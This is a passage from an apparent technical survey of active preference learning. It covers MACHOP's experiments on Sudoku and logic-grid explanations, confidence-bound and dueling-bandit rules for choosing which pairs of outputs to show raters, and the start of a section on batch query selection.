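Foschini and colleagues tested MACHOP on simulated raters first and then on 30 people. The researchers knew the simulated raters' true preference weights, so they could calculate regret and add the method's components one at a time. The people tried only the finished method and the Choice Perceptron.

### Puzzles and simulated raters

Besides Sudokus, the study used logic-grid puzzles, in which the player uses clues to match items from several sets. In one example, the player must work out which ghost haunts each house, which street the house is on and in which month investigators visited it. One clue is that they visited Victor's house a month after Lady Grey's.

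An explanation of a step can use the clues and two general rules. The first rule is that each house has exactly one ghost, street and month. The second is that matches carry over, so if Victor haunts Markmanor and the visit to Markmanor was in May, then the visit to Victor's house was in May. As with Sudoku, twelve counts describe each explanation, but their values vary more widely here.

Each training run had 100 queries. The team created ten simulated raters and ran every version of the method five times with each. Before that, they picked a learning rate for each version from five values between 0.1 and 10, using four raters and three runs.

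A simulated rater's weight on each objective is 10^j, with j drawn at random between −2 and 2, so one kind of constraint can matter up to 10,000 times as much as another. If j can take any value in that range, the largest of twelve weights is typically around 60 and half are below 1, so a few objectives determine most of the rater's answers.

The probability that the rater has no preference between outputs y and y′ is

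P(no preference) = exp(−|f(y) − f(y′)|)

where f is the score under the true weights. This gives 14% for a gap of 2 points and 90% for a gap of 0.1. The rater also mislabels 10% of pairs. Two explanations that differ only on objectives with tiny weights will nearly always get a "no preference" answer, and the weights then stay as they are.

To measure regret, the team solved a puzzle using the sequence of explanations that was best for the rater. At each position, they used the learned weights to choose an explanation and calculated its relative regret, which they averaged over all positions. The puzzle still followed the best sequence, so a bad choice did not affect later positions. Lower scores are better, and an average regret of 2.0 means that the chosen explanations scored, on average, three times as high as the best ones. Regret can be this large because a single constraint with a weight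 of 60 can outweigh everything in the best explanation.

### Four ways of scaling the objectives

An objective's scale affects the perceptron update as well as the distance. An objective with large counts gets large weight updates even if the rater hardly cares about it.

Foschini and colleagues compared raw counts with three kinds of scaling. The standard method divides each objective by the range between its lowest and highest possible values. The highest value, called the nadir point when lower is better, is hard to calculate. The team approximated it by finding the explanation with the highest count in puzzles with a single entry missing, where the most facts are available. Cumulative scaling divides by the highest value in any pair so far, and local scaling divides by the higher of the two values in the current pair.

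The table applies all four to a case where a rater picks B = (8,1) over A = (4,3). The starting weights are (1,1) and the learning rate is 0.5. The limits for nadir-point and cumulative scaling are invented, and the lowest possible values are assumed to be zero.

| Scaling | Limit for facts, constraints | Scaled difference | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −4, 2 | −1, 2 |
| Nadir point | 40, 10 | −0.10, 0.20 | 0.95, 1.10 |
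| Cumulative | 16, 4 | −0.25, 0.50 | 0.88, 1.25 |
| Local | 8, 3 | −0.50, 0.67 | 0.75, 1.33 |

Without scaling, one label turns the weight on facts negative. With nadir-point scaling, the same label hardly changes either weight.

Nadir-point scaling led to much higher regret than the other methods, especially on logic grids. Cumulative and local scaling gave the lowest regret. Local scaling was best on average, so the team used it in all later tests.

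Their explanation is that the approximate nadir point is too high, which makes the scaled values too small. Small steps can't be the whole problem, because a higher learning rate would compensate, and the tuning allowed rates up to 10 but selected 0.1 or 0.5 for nadir-point scaling. It seems more likely that the limits are too high by different amounts. If the limit is far too high for one objective and about right for another, the first will be learned much more slowly at any learning rate.

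Scaling also affects how well the non-domination filter works, although it can't change which outputs dominate each other. The version with the filter did worse with raw counts. This may be because near-copies differ by only one or two facts, so the weight moves in small steps, while outputs that pose a real trade-off can differ by ten facts and move the weight by ten times the learning rate.

Local scaling makes the same extra fact count for more in a short explanation than in a long one, which conflicts with the linear score the system is learning. A difference between one constraint and none becomes 1, the largest possible value, but a difference between eight facts and seven becomes 1/8. Local scaling also can't be applied in full while the solver is searching for the second output, because the limits depend on that output. It can correct the update, but it doesn't fix the problem of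 scale in the distance.

### The contribution of each component

The team tested the filter with each kind of scaling on both puzzles, eight setups in all. Regret was lower with the filter in seven of them. In their extended version, Foschini and colleagues call the reduction significant, but in the conference proceedings they say only that regret was lower. They don't name a statistical test for the simulations in either version.

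They then kept the filter and local scaling and varied the weights in the distance. UCB weights reduced average regret by about 40% on both puzzles compared with no weights. The learned preference weights helped on Sudoku but not on logic grids.

The next table compares complete methods after 100 queries. Both lower rows include the filter and local scaling.

| Method | Sudoku, mean | Sudoku, worst | Logic grids, mean | Logic grids, median | Logic grids, worst |
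|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice Perceptron | 2.01 | 13.9 | 3.80 | 0.88 | 27.4 |
| Learned weights in the distance | 0.51 | 2.7 | 1.70 | 0.51 | 25.7 |
| MACHOP (UCB weights) | 0.41 | 2.7 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 3.8 |

Foschini and colleagues report an overall reduction of 80% for both puzzles, but the mean fell by 80% for Sudoku and 75% for logic grids. The median for logic grids fell by only about a third, so much of the improvement there came from avoiding a few disastrous results.

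On logic grids, learned weights did at least as well as UCB weights in a typical run, with slightly lower regret at the 25th percentile, the median and the 75th percentile. Their mean regret was higher because their worst results were far worse, which fits the team's warning that learned weights can lock in early mistakes.

Results varied widely. On Sudoku, the Choice Perceptron averaged 2.0 ± 2.9 and MACHOP 0.4 ± 0.4; on logic grids, they averaged 3.8 ± 7.7 and 0.9 ± 1.0. If the ± values are standard deviations over 50 independent runs, the means differ by about four standard errors on Sudoku and 2.6 on logic grids. But the runs are not fully independent, since each rater accounts for five of them, so the result for logic grids is less certain than the size of the reduction suggests.

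Most of the reduction in regret came from the filter and local scaling, before the UCB weights were added. If the weights cut regret by 40%, then regret without them was about 0.7 on Sudoku and 1.6 on logic grids, and the filter and local scaling would account for roughly four-fifths of the total improvement. Some of that may be due to scaling rather than better pairs, because the team specifies local scaling only for MACHOP in this comparison.

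The two methods used different learning rates, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of the UCB weights. On Sudoku, the tuned rate was 10 for the filter with an unweighted distance and 0.5 for MACHOP. On logic grids, the rates were 5 and 0.5. A rate 20 times as high makes the learned weights, and so the gaps between scores, roughly 20 times as large, while an unweighted distance stays the same. The filter with an unweighted distance therefore chose its second output almost entirely by score. MACHOP may have done better partly because distance had more influence, not only because it emphasised the right objectives. Testing both with the same learning rate would help separate these effects.

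The tuning was also coarse. In 13 of the 24 combinations of puzzle and method, the selected rate was the highest or lowest of the five values tested, so a rate outside that range might have worked better.

### Waiting time

Before showing a pair, the system has to choose which deduction to explain and how to explain it. In the standard version, the solver searches the explanations of every open deduction, so the two outputs may explain different cells. The team also tried fixing the order of deductions in advance, so that the solver only had to find two explanations of the same deduction. They set this order either at random or by always taking the deduction whose explanation used the fewest facts and constraints in total.

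| Choice of deduction | Regret, Sudoku | Regret, logic grids | Seconds per query, Sudoku | Seconds per query, logic grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During the search | 0.4 ± 0.4 | 0.9 ± 1.0 | 35.6 ± 38.3 | 49.2 ± 15.1 |
| Random order | 0.7 ± 0.8 | 2.7 ± 9.7 | 44.2 ± 44.7 | 11.2 ± 1.9 |
| Smallest explanation first | 0.6 ± 0.4 | 1.4 ± 3.2 | 12.5 ± 26.7 | 8.3 ± 1.0 |

At these speeds, a rater who answers 100 queries would wait about an hour for Sudoku explanations and 82 minutes for logic grid explanations. Taking the smallest explanations first cuts the wait to 21 minutes for Sudoku and 14 minutes for logic grids. A random order was slower than the full search on Sudoku because some randomly chosen deductions only have complicated explanations, which take a long time to compute.

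Foschini and colleagues describe the loss of quality as slight. With the smallest explanations first, mean regret rose by 43% on both puzzles, although it stayed well below that of the Choice Perceptron. Median regret doubled on Sudoku, from 0.27 to 0.54, but fell on logic grids, from 0.58 to 0.48. The mean rose on logic grids because of a few bad results, the worst of them 16.5. A designer who cares about typical results might therefore show the smallest explanations first for logic grids but not for Sudoku.

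Waits were much shorter in the study with human participants. MACHOP took 1.4 seconds per query at 10 queries and 3.0 seconds at 50, while the Choice Perceptron took 0.9 and 1.3 seconds. The team explains that the simulations were slower because some simulated raters preferred complex explanations, which take longer to find. At 50 queries MACHOP took more than twice as long as the Choice Perceptron, but the difference hardly matters when waits last only a few seconds.

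In *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations*, Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues (2025) generate explanations starting from the proofs that some solvers produce along with their answers. This approach might shorten the longer waits.

### Thirty people and a fixed reference

The 30 participants trained both methods on Sudoku, answering up to 50 queries for each. After 10, 30 and 50 queries, the team tested the learned weights on a new puzzle with 56 steps. At each step, the participant saw the explanation chosen using those weights next to the smallest explanation, and picked one or said they had no preference. Each person therefore saw 336 test pairs (2 methods × 3 tests × 56 steps).

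The smallest explanation is a sensible point of comparison because it needs no training. The table gives the average share of steps at which participants chose each answer.

| Queries answered | Method | Preferred the learned explanation | Preferred the smallest | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | MACHOP | 25.2% | 52.2% | 22.6% |
| 10 | Choice Perceptron | 16.2% | 63.3% | 20.5% |
| 30 | MACHOP | 70.7% | 10.8% | 18.5% |
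| 30 | Choice Perceptron | 44.8% | 33.2% | 22.1% |
| 50 | MACHOP | 72.6% | 13.2% | 14.3% |
| 50 | Choice Perceptron | 38.8% | 42.5% | 18.7% |

After 10 queries, both methods did worse than the reference, so someone willing to answer only ten questions would have been better off with the smallest explanations and no questions. Training may even have made the explanations worse at first. Foschini and colleagues give equal weights as an example of a starting point, and these would already favour explanations with few facts and constraints. Ten labels are also very few for learning twelve weights.

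After 30 queries, when participants had a preference, they chose MACHOP's explanation over the smallest one 87% of the time, compared with 57% for the Choice Perceptron's. Another 20 queries hardly changed the result for MACHOP, so most of the benefit came between the 10th and 30th queries.

The Choice Perceptron got worse between 30 and 50 queries. The team suspects overfitting from too much exploitation, meaning the method kept choosing queries about explanations close to the one it currently ranked highest. This fits the earlier analysis of near-copies. But the drop was only 6 percentage points, individual results varied widely, and the paper reports no test of whether the drop could be due to chance.

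The difference between MACHOP and the Choice Perceptron is much better supported. After 30 and 50 queries, no participant chose the Choice Perceptron's explanations more often than MACHOP's. A one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between each participant's two results by size and checks whether they mostly favour one method, gave a p-value below 0.001 after 10 queries and below one in a million after 30 and 50.

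They also calculated Cliff's delta, which measures how much two sets of results overlap. Across all pairings of a MACHOP result with a Choice Perceptron result, it is the share in which MACHOP is higher minus the share in which it is lower. A value of 0 means no overall advantage, and 1 means no overlap. Cliff's delta was 0.37 after 10 queries, 0.62 after 30 and 0.71 after 50.

MACHOP was also more consistent across participants. After 50 queries, participants preferred its explanations at between 45% and 93% of steps, depending on the person. For the Choice Perceptron, the range was 0% to 91%, with a median of 45%, about the same as MACHOP's lowest result.

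This comparison is indirect because the test never put the two methods' explanations side by side. The paper doesn't report the order in which participants trained the methods. If many used the same method first, practice or fatigue could have affected the results, although probably not enough to explain such a large difference.

### Missing comparisons and later work

The main weakness of the simulations is that the simulated raters judge explanations by a weighted sum of exactly the twelve counts that the system uses. The study with people addresses this, because participants could judge explanations however they liked, and MACHOP still did well. But participants compared only the complete methods, and only on Sudoku, so the evidence for the individual components and for logic grids comes entirely from simulated raters.

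Neither part of the study included random pairs, so the results don't show how much MACHOP improves on random selection. The study also left out the method of Defresne and colleagues, two of whom also worked on MACHOP. That method's maximum-likelihood update moves the weights less after an obvious answer, so it might have reduced the damage from the Choice Perceptron's near-copies without changing the pairs.

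The results also depend on having good objectives. The twelve counts record how many facts and constraints an explanation uses and whether they are close to the cell in question, but a player may also care whether the facts form a pattern that is easy to spot. The system can't learn a preference that its objectives don't describe, however the pairs are chosen. It also learns the same weights for every position, although a player might want different explanations on a nearly empty grid and a nearly full one. Foschini and colleagues suggest learning nonlinear preferences and choosing the next puzzle position based on what the system still has to learn, which their current method ignores.

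Some members of the team later adapted pairwise preference learning to factories that assemble many different products in small numbers, and compared it with methods based on trade-offs (Foschini, Gamba and colleagues, 2026, *From CP Modeling to Preference Elicitation in HMLV Assembly Problems*). No independent replication of the puzzle experiments appears to have been published by October 2026.

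## Upper confidence bounds on outputs and on pairs

MACHOP can give each objective its own bonus because every explanation comes with twelve named counts. Chatbot replies and images usually have only a single score from a reward model, where higher is better. If the system also estimates how uncertain that score is, it can compute an upper confidence bound on each output's score, or on the difference between two outputs' scores, and use these bounds to choose pairs.

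### Dropping outputs that can no longer win

Suppose three outputs have intervals that very probably contain their true scores: X from 1.8 to 2.2, Y from 1.65 to 2.15 and Z from −1 to 1. Even if X is at the bottom of its interval and Z is at the top, X scores 0.8 higher. The system can therefore drop Z, as it does any output whose upper bound lies below another output's lower bound. Y stays because its upper bound of 2.15 is above X's lower bound of 1.8.

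Like the Pareto filter, the confidence test excludes any output that loses under every preference still considered possible. The Pareto filter allows all non-negative weights, however many labels the rater has given, while the confidence test allows only scores inside the current intervals, so it excludes more outputs as labels narrow those intervals. The confidence test is also less certain, because an interval can miss the true score. The system may then drop the best output and stop collecting the labels that would correct the mistake.

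The test works better on the gap between two scores than on the scores themselves. For the Sudoku explanations, lower scores are better and the weight on facts, w_1, lies between 0 and 1. A scores 3 + w_1 and C scores 3 + 2w_1, so their intervals are 3 to 4 and 3 to 5. These intervals overlap even though A beats C for every positive w_1. C's score minus A's is w_1, which is never negative, so an interval on the gap is enough to drop C.

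Intervals on gaps also reflect earlier labels. Once an error-free rater has picked B over A, B beats A, C and D under every remaining weight, so those three can be dropped. Dropping them makes sense only when the goal is to find the best output. It would exclude the earlier comparison of A with the padded explanation, which is informative about the weights even though B beats both.

Without scores or features, elimination takes many labels. The Interleaved Filter, which Stanford's lecture slides describe, keeps a current favourite and compares it with the remaining rivals. It drops a rival once

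favourite's share of wins − √(4 ln(1/δ) / n) > 1/2, with δ = 1/(T K²)

where n is the number of comparisons between the two, K the number of outputs and T the total number of rounds. With three outputs and 1,000 rounds, a favourite that wins 90% of the time needs 228 comparisons to eliminate a rival. One that wins 70% of the time needs 911.

### Candidate sets in dueling bandits

The Interleaved Filter is a method for the dueling-bandit problem, a version of the slot-machine problem in which each round compares two arms (here, outputs) and reveals only which one won. The slides define strong regret by how far the worse of the two outputs shown falls short of the best output, and weak regret by how far the better one does. Comparing the best output with itself gives zero regret under both definitions but provides no new information.

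Relative UCB, a method from 2014, tracks a win rate for every pair and adds a bonus that shrinks as comparisons of that pair accumulate. An output remains a candidate as long as its win rate plus bonus is at least one half against every rival. The method picks one candidate as the first output, then pairs it with the rival that has the highest win rate plus bonus against it. It assumes that one output beats all the others. Barring ties, this assumption holds for a rater whose preferences follow a single score for each output, but it can fail for a group of raters, because a majority can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

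Saha's maximum-informative-pair rule of 2021 uses features, so a label on one pair also narrows the confidence intervals of others. The rule keeps every output that could still have the highest score and shows the two whose score gap is most uncertain. This limits regret because the rule stops showing outputs once they can't be the best, even if their scores are still uncertain.

When people are paid for each answer, the number of answers needed matters more than low regret. Yan, Craswell and colleagues (2022), in *Human Preferences as Dueling Bandits*, wanted to find the best answers to search queries and paid nearly 36 cents per judgement. At that price, the 228 comparisons above would cost about $82, and each would need a different person because judgements of a pair must be independent. They therefore looked for a method that needs few labels overall and few per pair, and that can handle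 near-ties.

In theory, most dueling-bandit methods fall short of these requirements. The original version of double Thompson sampling has a regret bound that grows with the square of the number of outputs. A variant called MergeDTS avoids this by comparing outputs in small batches and pairing the current favourite with its worst competitor to eliminate outputs quickly. But its guarantee assumes a single winner and no ties among good outputs. Because human judgements break such assumptions, Yan and colleagues compared the methods in simulations. They chose a modified version of a tournament-like procedure and used it to collect over 10,000 judgements.

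### Four rules for choosing the pair

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, use an ensemble of reward models to put an interval around each response's score: the average prediction plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation. From these intervals they calculate the highest and lowest plausible probability that the rater prefers y to y′:

highest probability = s(upper bound of y − lower bound of y′)

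lowest probability = s(lower bound of y − upper bound of y′)

where s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the Bradley-Terry formula for outputs on which higher scores are better. The three responses from before give these values:

| Preference | Highest probability | Lowest probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 0.634 | 0.413 | 0.221 |
| X over Z | 0.961 | 0.690 | 0.271 |
| Y over Z | 0.959 | 0.657 | 0.302 |

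InfoMax, their version of Saha's rule, picks the pair with the largest difference between the two probabilities. Among all three responses, it picks Y and Z, because Z has the widest interval and Y's is slightly wider than X's. If the system has already dropped Z, it picks X and Y, the only pair left. Considering every response suits a reward model that has to score poor responses as well as good ones, while the version with a candidate set is better for finding the best response.

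MaxMinLCB uses the lower confidence bound on the probability that one response beats another. For each response, it finds the rival against which this bound is lowest. If these minimums are 41% for X against Y, 37% for Y against X, and 4% for Z against X, the rule picks X as the first output because its minimum is the highest. It picks Y as the second because Y is the rival that gives X its minimum.

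When each response has its own interval, the second output is always the remaining one with the highest upper bound. MaxMinLCB therefore leaves out Z without needing an elimination step. If Z's interval ran from −1 to 3, Z would become the second output, because it might be the best of the three. The rule tests only responses that could plausibly be best, so it suits a system whose users have to read or use what it shows them.

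Double Thompson sampling makes a similar choice using random draws. The system draws a plausible score for every response and picks the response with the highest score, then draws new scores to pick the second. If each interval covers two standard deviations on either side of a normally distributed estimate, X has the highest score in 73% of rounds, Y in 27% and Z almost never. Both rounds pick the same response 61% of the time. When that happens, the system repeats the second round until it picks a different response, so the final pair is nearly always X and Y. The original method samples win rates instead of scores, and it first excludes responses that are unlikely to be the best according to confidence bounds.

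DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest upper bound on the probability that the rater prefers one response to the other. Here that pair is X and Z, just ahead of Y and Z. The rule pairs the response that has the highest upper bound with the one that has the lowest lower bound, unless the same response has both. The rater will choose X over Z with a probability between 69% and 96%, so the label is fairly predictable. That matters less here because the purpose is to make training examples for a language model rather than to learn about the rater. Melikidze and colleagues build on the hypothesis that such training depends more on the difference in quality between two responses than on how good either one is. If so, eliminating Z would defeat the purpose. They also propose a random counterpart, which pairs the response that scores highest in one random draw with the response that scores lowest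 in another. They report that both rules did better than the dueling-bandit rules on language-model data.

All four rules work poorly if the ensemble's members share an error, because the interval is then narrow but centered on the wrong value. If a good response has a low score and a narrow interval, InfoMax, MaxMinLCB and double Thompson sampling would all pass over it. DeltaUCB might still show it, but as the presumed worse response in the pair.

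### An upper confidence bound over a pool of solutions

Defresne and colleagues brought upper confidence bounds to the tasks for which Dragone and colleagues had designed the Choice Perceptron. Their system searches a precomputed pool of solutions and keeps 25 sets of preference weights, which start from different random values and learn from the same labels. If μ(y) is the average of the 25 scores for solution y and σ(y) is their spread, then

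UCB(y) = (1 − γ) μ(y) + γ σ(y), with γ = 1/t in round t

The influence of uncertainty therefore declines, just as the influence of distance does in the Choice Perceptron. Unlike UCB1, the formula does not count how often the system has shown a solution, so a neglected solution does not regain priority.

To make the two outputs differ, the system groups the pool into five clusters of outputs with similar objective values, picks two clusters at random and shows the output with the highest upper confidence bound from each. After every label other than "no preference", it refits all 25 sets of weights to the whole collection of labels by maximum likelihood.

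The tasks were again to configure computers and to plan delivery routes that balance factors such as driving time and fuel against a penalty for skipped stops. The system learned from 50 routing problems and then had to solve ten new ones. Twenty simulated raters answered 100 queries each. The table separates the choice of pairs from the update. A rater counts as satisfied if they are indifferent between the final solution and the best one.

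| Task | Choice of pairs | Update | Relative regret | Queries to reach 10% regret | Satisfied raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | Choice Perceptron | Perceptron | 6.6% | 51 | 55% |
| Computers | UCB | Perceptron | 7.7% | 67 | 45% |
| Computers | Choice Perceptron | Maximum likelihood | 8.6% | 47 | 50% |
| Computers | UCB | Maximum likelihood | 2.2% | 50 | 80% |
| Routes, 10 stops | Choice Perceptron | Perceptron | 2.7% | 66 | 75% |
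| Routes, 10 stops | UCB | Perceptron | 1.1% | 29 | 100% |
| Routes, 10 stops | Choice Perceptron | Maximum likelihood | 1.4% | 25 | 100% |
| Routes, 10 stops | UCB | Maximum likelihood | 0.5% | 20 | 100% |

Each change helped by itself on routes, but on computers either change alone increased regret, and only both together reduced it, by two thirds. A selection rule can therefore look better or worse depending on the update it is tested with.

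The pool could also have contributed, because the Choice Perceptron built its outputs with a solver in these tests. On routes with 20 stops, where the solver was too slow, both complete methods used the same pool. Regret was 1.4% for the new method and 2.9% for the Choice Perceptron. On the computer task, the solver took 0.54 seconds per query, compared with 0.004 seconds for a search of the pool.

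The uncertainty bonus accounts for little of the improvement. On the computer task, selecting by spread alone left a regret of 8.0%, selecting by average score alone left 2.7%, and the full formula left 2.2%. The last two differ by less than two standard errors. Most of the benefit came from showing solutions that already looked good, which makes sense when the goal is to recommend one good solution.

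The formula also rates each solution separately, so it can choose two solutions whose scores are uncertain for the same reason, and the difference between those scores can be nearly certain. Defresne and colleagues suggest that a rule defined on pairs could do better.

### A favourite and its strongest challenger

Neural-ADB uses such a rule. Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, designed it for scores that come from a neural network. In each round, the system first chooses a prompt, looking for one with a pair of responses that differ in a way earlier comparisons have hardly covered. The first output is the response with the highest estimated score. The second has the highest sum of estimated score and a bonus proportional to

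√(dᵀ V⁻¹ d)

Here d is the difference between the two responses' features, and V is a starting matrix plus the sum of d dᵀ over all earlier pairs. In Neural-ADB, the features come from the network's gradients, which measure how its output changes with its parameters.

Unlike MACHOP's counts, this bonus depends on which trade-off rates earlier pairs have tested. In the earlier example, each of 20 pairs traded two facts against one constraint. If V started as the identity matrix, a new pair that trades four facts against two constraints, which is the same rate, has a bonus of 0.44. A pair that trades four facts against one constraint has a bonus of 0.98, although its outputs are closer together, because no earlier pair tested that rate.

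Verma and colleagues tested Neural-ADB only on artificial data, with 10 outputs per prompt, 20 features and three formulas for the true score. The UCB version had a smaller average shortfall than rival methods for all three formulas, and a smaller worst-case shortfall for two of them. The practical algorithm is simpler than the one in their proofs. The proofs require a network whose width grows with the number of labels, whereas the experiments used two layers of 50 units and a fixed bonus size.

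USERALIGN also sets a favourite against a challenger, but its purpose is to find one good response for one user within a few questions. Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, start with a pool of 20 texts or 40 images for the user's question. The method then repeats these steps:

1. Fit preference weights to the answers so far, and take the response they rate highest as the first output.
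2. Find all the weights that the answers have not ruled out.
3. Among these weights and all responses, find the combination that gives a response the largest lead over the first output. That response is the second output.
4. If this largest lead is below a threshold ε, stop and recommend the first output. Otherwise, ask the user.

The main difficulty is in step 2. To allow for mistakes, the theoretical version keeps any weights that fit the answers almost as well as the best ones, but the margin it allows is very wide. With the paper's settings, 23 answers can't rule out any weights when there are two features, and more than 400 still can't when there are 64.

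The practical version assumes that the user never errs and discards all weights that contradict an answer, as the original polyhedral method does. If no weights remain, it keeps only the fitted ones. No challenger can then lead the first output, so the session ends. With 64 features and ten questions, the weights will rarely run out, because some set of weights fits nearly any ten answers. A wrong answer therefore tends to go unnoticed. Pădurean and colleagues consider the assumption of no errors realistic for short sessions in which people know what they want.

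The practical version was tested on 960 people recruited online. Some played a persona described to them, and others followed their own taste. Each question came with a default response, and the table gives the share of participants who preferred the method's final choice to the default. The comparison method fits the same kind of weights to answers about random pairs.

| Task | Preferences | Labels | Random pairs | USERALIGN |
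|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food suggestions | Persona | 5 | 71.7% | 82.5% |
| Food suggestions | Persona | 10 | 78.3% | 89.2% |
| Food suggestions | Own | 5 | 73.3% | 79.2% |
| Food suggestions | Own | 10 | 76.7% | 85.8% |
| Images | Persona | 10 | 75.6% | 81.7% |
| Images | Persona | 20 | 81.5% | 90.0% |
| Images | Own | 10 | 78.3% | 79.8% |
| Images | Own | 20 | 79.2% | 82.4% |

Under all four conditions, USERALIGN did at least as well with half the labels as random pairs did with the full number. Random pairs were still a strong baseline, since a response picked at random from the pool beat the default only 42% to 47% of the time. The percentages have standard errors of about 3 to 4 points, so the small advantage for images and people's own taste could be chance. Unlike the MACHOP experiments, this study compared selected pairs with random pairs using real people.

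### Choosing what a robot tries

A robot must carry out movements before anyone can compare them, so exploration starts with the choice of movement. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for simulated robot arms that applies optimism both when choosing movements and when choosing pairs to label. While planning, the robot predicts the results of many action sequences and rates each by its expected reward plus bonuses for uncertainty about the reward, about how the world will respond and about the long-term value of where the sequence ends. It then carries out the first action of the best plan and plans again. To request labels, the system ranks pairs of recorded movements by a combination of predicted preference and uncertainty about the reward.

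On ten tasks, such as opening a drawer or hammering a nail, UBP2's success rate averaged 76.1% over all of training. A version without optimism averaged 62.6%, and two methods that do not plan with a learned model of the world averaged 60.8% and 61.6%. Since these averages include the early stages of training, they reflect how quickly each method learned as well as how good it became.

Removing only the optimistic choice of pairs lowered the average to 69.3%. Removing only the reward bonus from planning lowered it to 75.5%, so using uncertainty about the reward seems to have helped more in choosing pairs than in planning. These comparisons used five runs per task, with standard errors above 10 points on some of the harder tasks. The labels came from the simulator's true reward rather than from people.

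### Limiting regret or limiting labels

Some theoretical guarantees for these methods limit regret, which is how much the system loses by showing or using inferior outputs while it learns. They do not limit the number of labels if the system asks a question in every round. Others limit the number of labels but usually allow the system to show poor outputs while it learns.

In the table, T is the number of rounds, K the number of outputs, d the number of features and Δ the smallest gap between the best output and an inferior one. The table omits constants and minor factors.

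| Method | What the guarantee limits | Growth of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Double Thompson sampling, original | Regret | K² log T |
| Neural-ADB | Worst shortfall of the final choices after T labels | √(d̃/T), where d̃ is an effective number of features |
| USERALIGN, theoretical version | Labels before it stops | K² d / ε², or K² d / Δ² with Δ as the smallest gap between any two outputs, if that is larger than ε |
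| UBP2 | Regret over N episodes of movement | √N times a factor for the difficulty of learning the task |
| APPO | Regret and labels | d²/Δ for regret, d²/Δ² for labels |

Melikidze and colleagues state that MaxMinLCB also has a regret guarantee, and that InfoMax has a limit on the number of labels needed to find the best response. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, describe Saha's result as a regret guarantee instead. Under Neural-ADB's limit, halving the shortfall takes four times as many labels. Its choice of responses also has a regret guarantee. Defresne and colleagues prove no guarantee for their rule, and USERALIGN's guarantee does not cover the practical version that people tested.

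Ji and colleagues' method, APPO, is an early example of requesting labels only when uncertainty is high. In each round, it draws one response at random and finds the response with the highest upper confidence bound on its lead over the first. If the uncertainty about the gap between them is below a threshold, it uses both responses without requesting a label. Otherwise, it replaces the second response with one drawn from its current policy, requests a label from the rater and updates its estimates.

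Both limits stop growing with T because of the threshold. Ji and colleagues set it so low that, when the system doesn't ask, its chosen response falls short of the best one by less than Δ. Every inferior response falls short by at least Δ, so the shortfall must be zero. Rounds without a question therefore add no regret, and the number of rounds with a question is limited because each one reduces the uncertainty. With a threshold of zero, the system would ask every time, and its regret would grow with √T. However, setting the threshold requires knowing Δ in advance or searching for a suitable value.

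For language models, Ji and colleagues use a simpler version called ADPO. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. If the predicted score gap between the two responses is small, a human rater labels the pair. If the gap is large, ADPO trains on the model's own predicted label.

ADPO uses the predicted gap between two responses in place of the uncertainty in the theory. It requests a label whenever the gap is small, whether because the model's estimate is uncertain or because the responses are equally good. It never requests one when the model predicts a large gap in the wrong direction.

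On a dataset of 62,000 pairs, ADPO used about 32,000 labels and averaged 59.01 across six benchmarks, compared with 58.66 for DPO with all the labels. Most of the gain came from one benchmark for truthful answers, while the scores for mathematics and general knowledge fell.

Most of this result seems to come from the predicted labels rather than the choice of questions. Without predicted labels, the selective method averaged between 58.44 and 58.50 with 38,000 to 43,000 labels. Ordinary DPO reached 58.60 with about 35,700 labels and no selection.

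## Redundancy between queries asked together

The selection rules described so far mostly choose one pair, wait for its label and then choose the next. Many projects instead send raters batches of ten or several hundred pairs. Each pair in a batch may be informative on its own, but if the pairs are too similar, their labels provide much the same information.

### Why labels come in batches

Choosing one query at a time is slow because the system has to update its estimates and search for a new pair after every label. On four simulated robot tasks in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Biyik, Anari and Sadigh, 2024), one-at-a-time selection took between 36 and 146 seconds per query, while batches of ten took about 3. The comparison favours batches because the one-at-a-time method constructed its queries, while the batch methods chose theirs from a prepared pool.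 Batches would still save time if both methods used the same pool, because the system would score the pool only once for every ten labels.

Batches also let several people answer at the same time, provided they have similar preferences. For large language models, batches are almost unavoidable, because retraining after each label would take far too much computation. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) collected 320 labels between updates in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*.

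The disadvantage is that the system has to choose every query in a batch without knowing the answers to the others.

### Three good questions that are almost the same

Suppose again that the two weights for Sudoku explanations add up to 1, that the weight on facts is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that the rater never makes mistakes. The system can choose three of five queries, each comparing an explanation that has more facts with one that has more constraints.

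| Query | Trade-off | Splits the range of weights at | Information by itself (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 facts against 8 constraints | 0.50 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 8 facts against 7 constraints | 0.47 | 0.997 |
| 3 | 7 facts against 8 constraints | 0.53 | 0.997 |
| 4 | 3 facts against 1 constraint | 0.25 | 0.811 |
| 5 | 1 fact against 3 constraints | 0.75 | 0.811 |

Queries 1, 2 and 3 have the highest scores, which add up to 2.99 bits, but their labels together provide only 1.35 bits. The answer to query 1 nearly always determines the other two, because the three answers can differ only if the weight lies between 0.47 and 0.53. Queries 4 and 5 have lower scores, but together with query 1 they provide 2 bits, because the three queries divide the range into four equal parts.

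A system that chose from the same five queries one at a time would gain 2.28 bits on average from three labels. For instance, it would not ask query 4 after learning that the weight is above 0.5. So even the best batch yields less information per label than choosing each query in turn.

*Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (2025) describes the same problem in active learning generally. Ideally, one would calculate how much information each possible batch would provide as a whole, but there are too many batches to check. Choosing 10 queries from only 200 would mean comparing about 22 quadrillion batches.

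### Medoids and elimination

Biyik and colleagues compare several approximations that differ in how they choose ten queries from a shortlist of 200. All of them build the shortlist by scoring 500,000 random queries by information gain and keeping the best. They represent each query by the differences between its two outputs' features, so query 4 becomes (3, −1).

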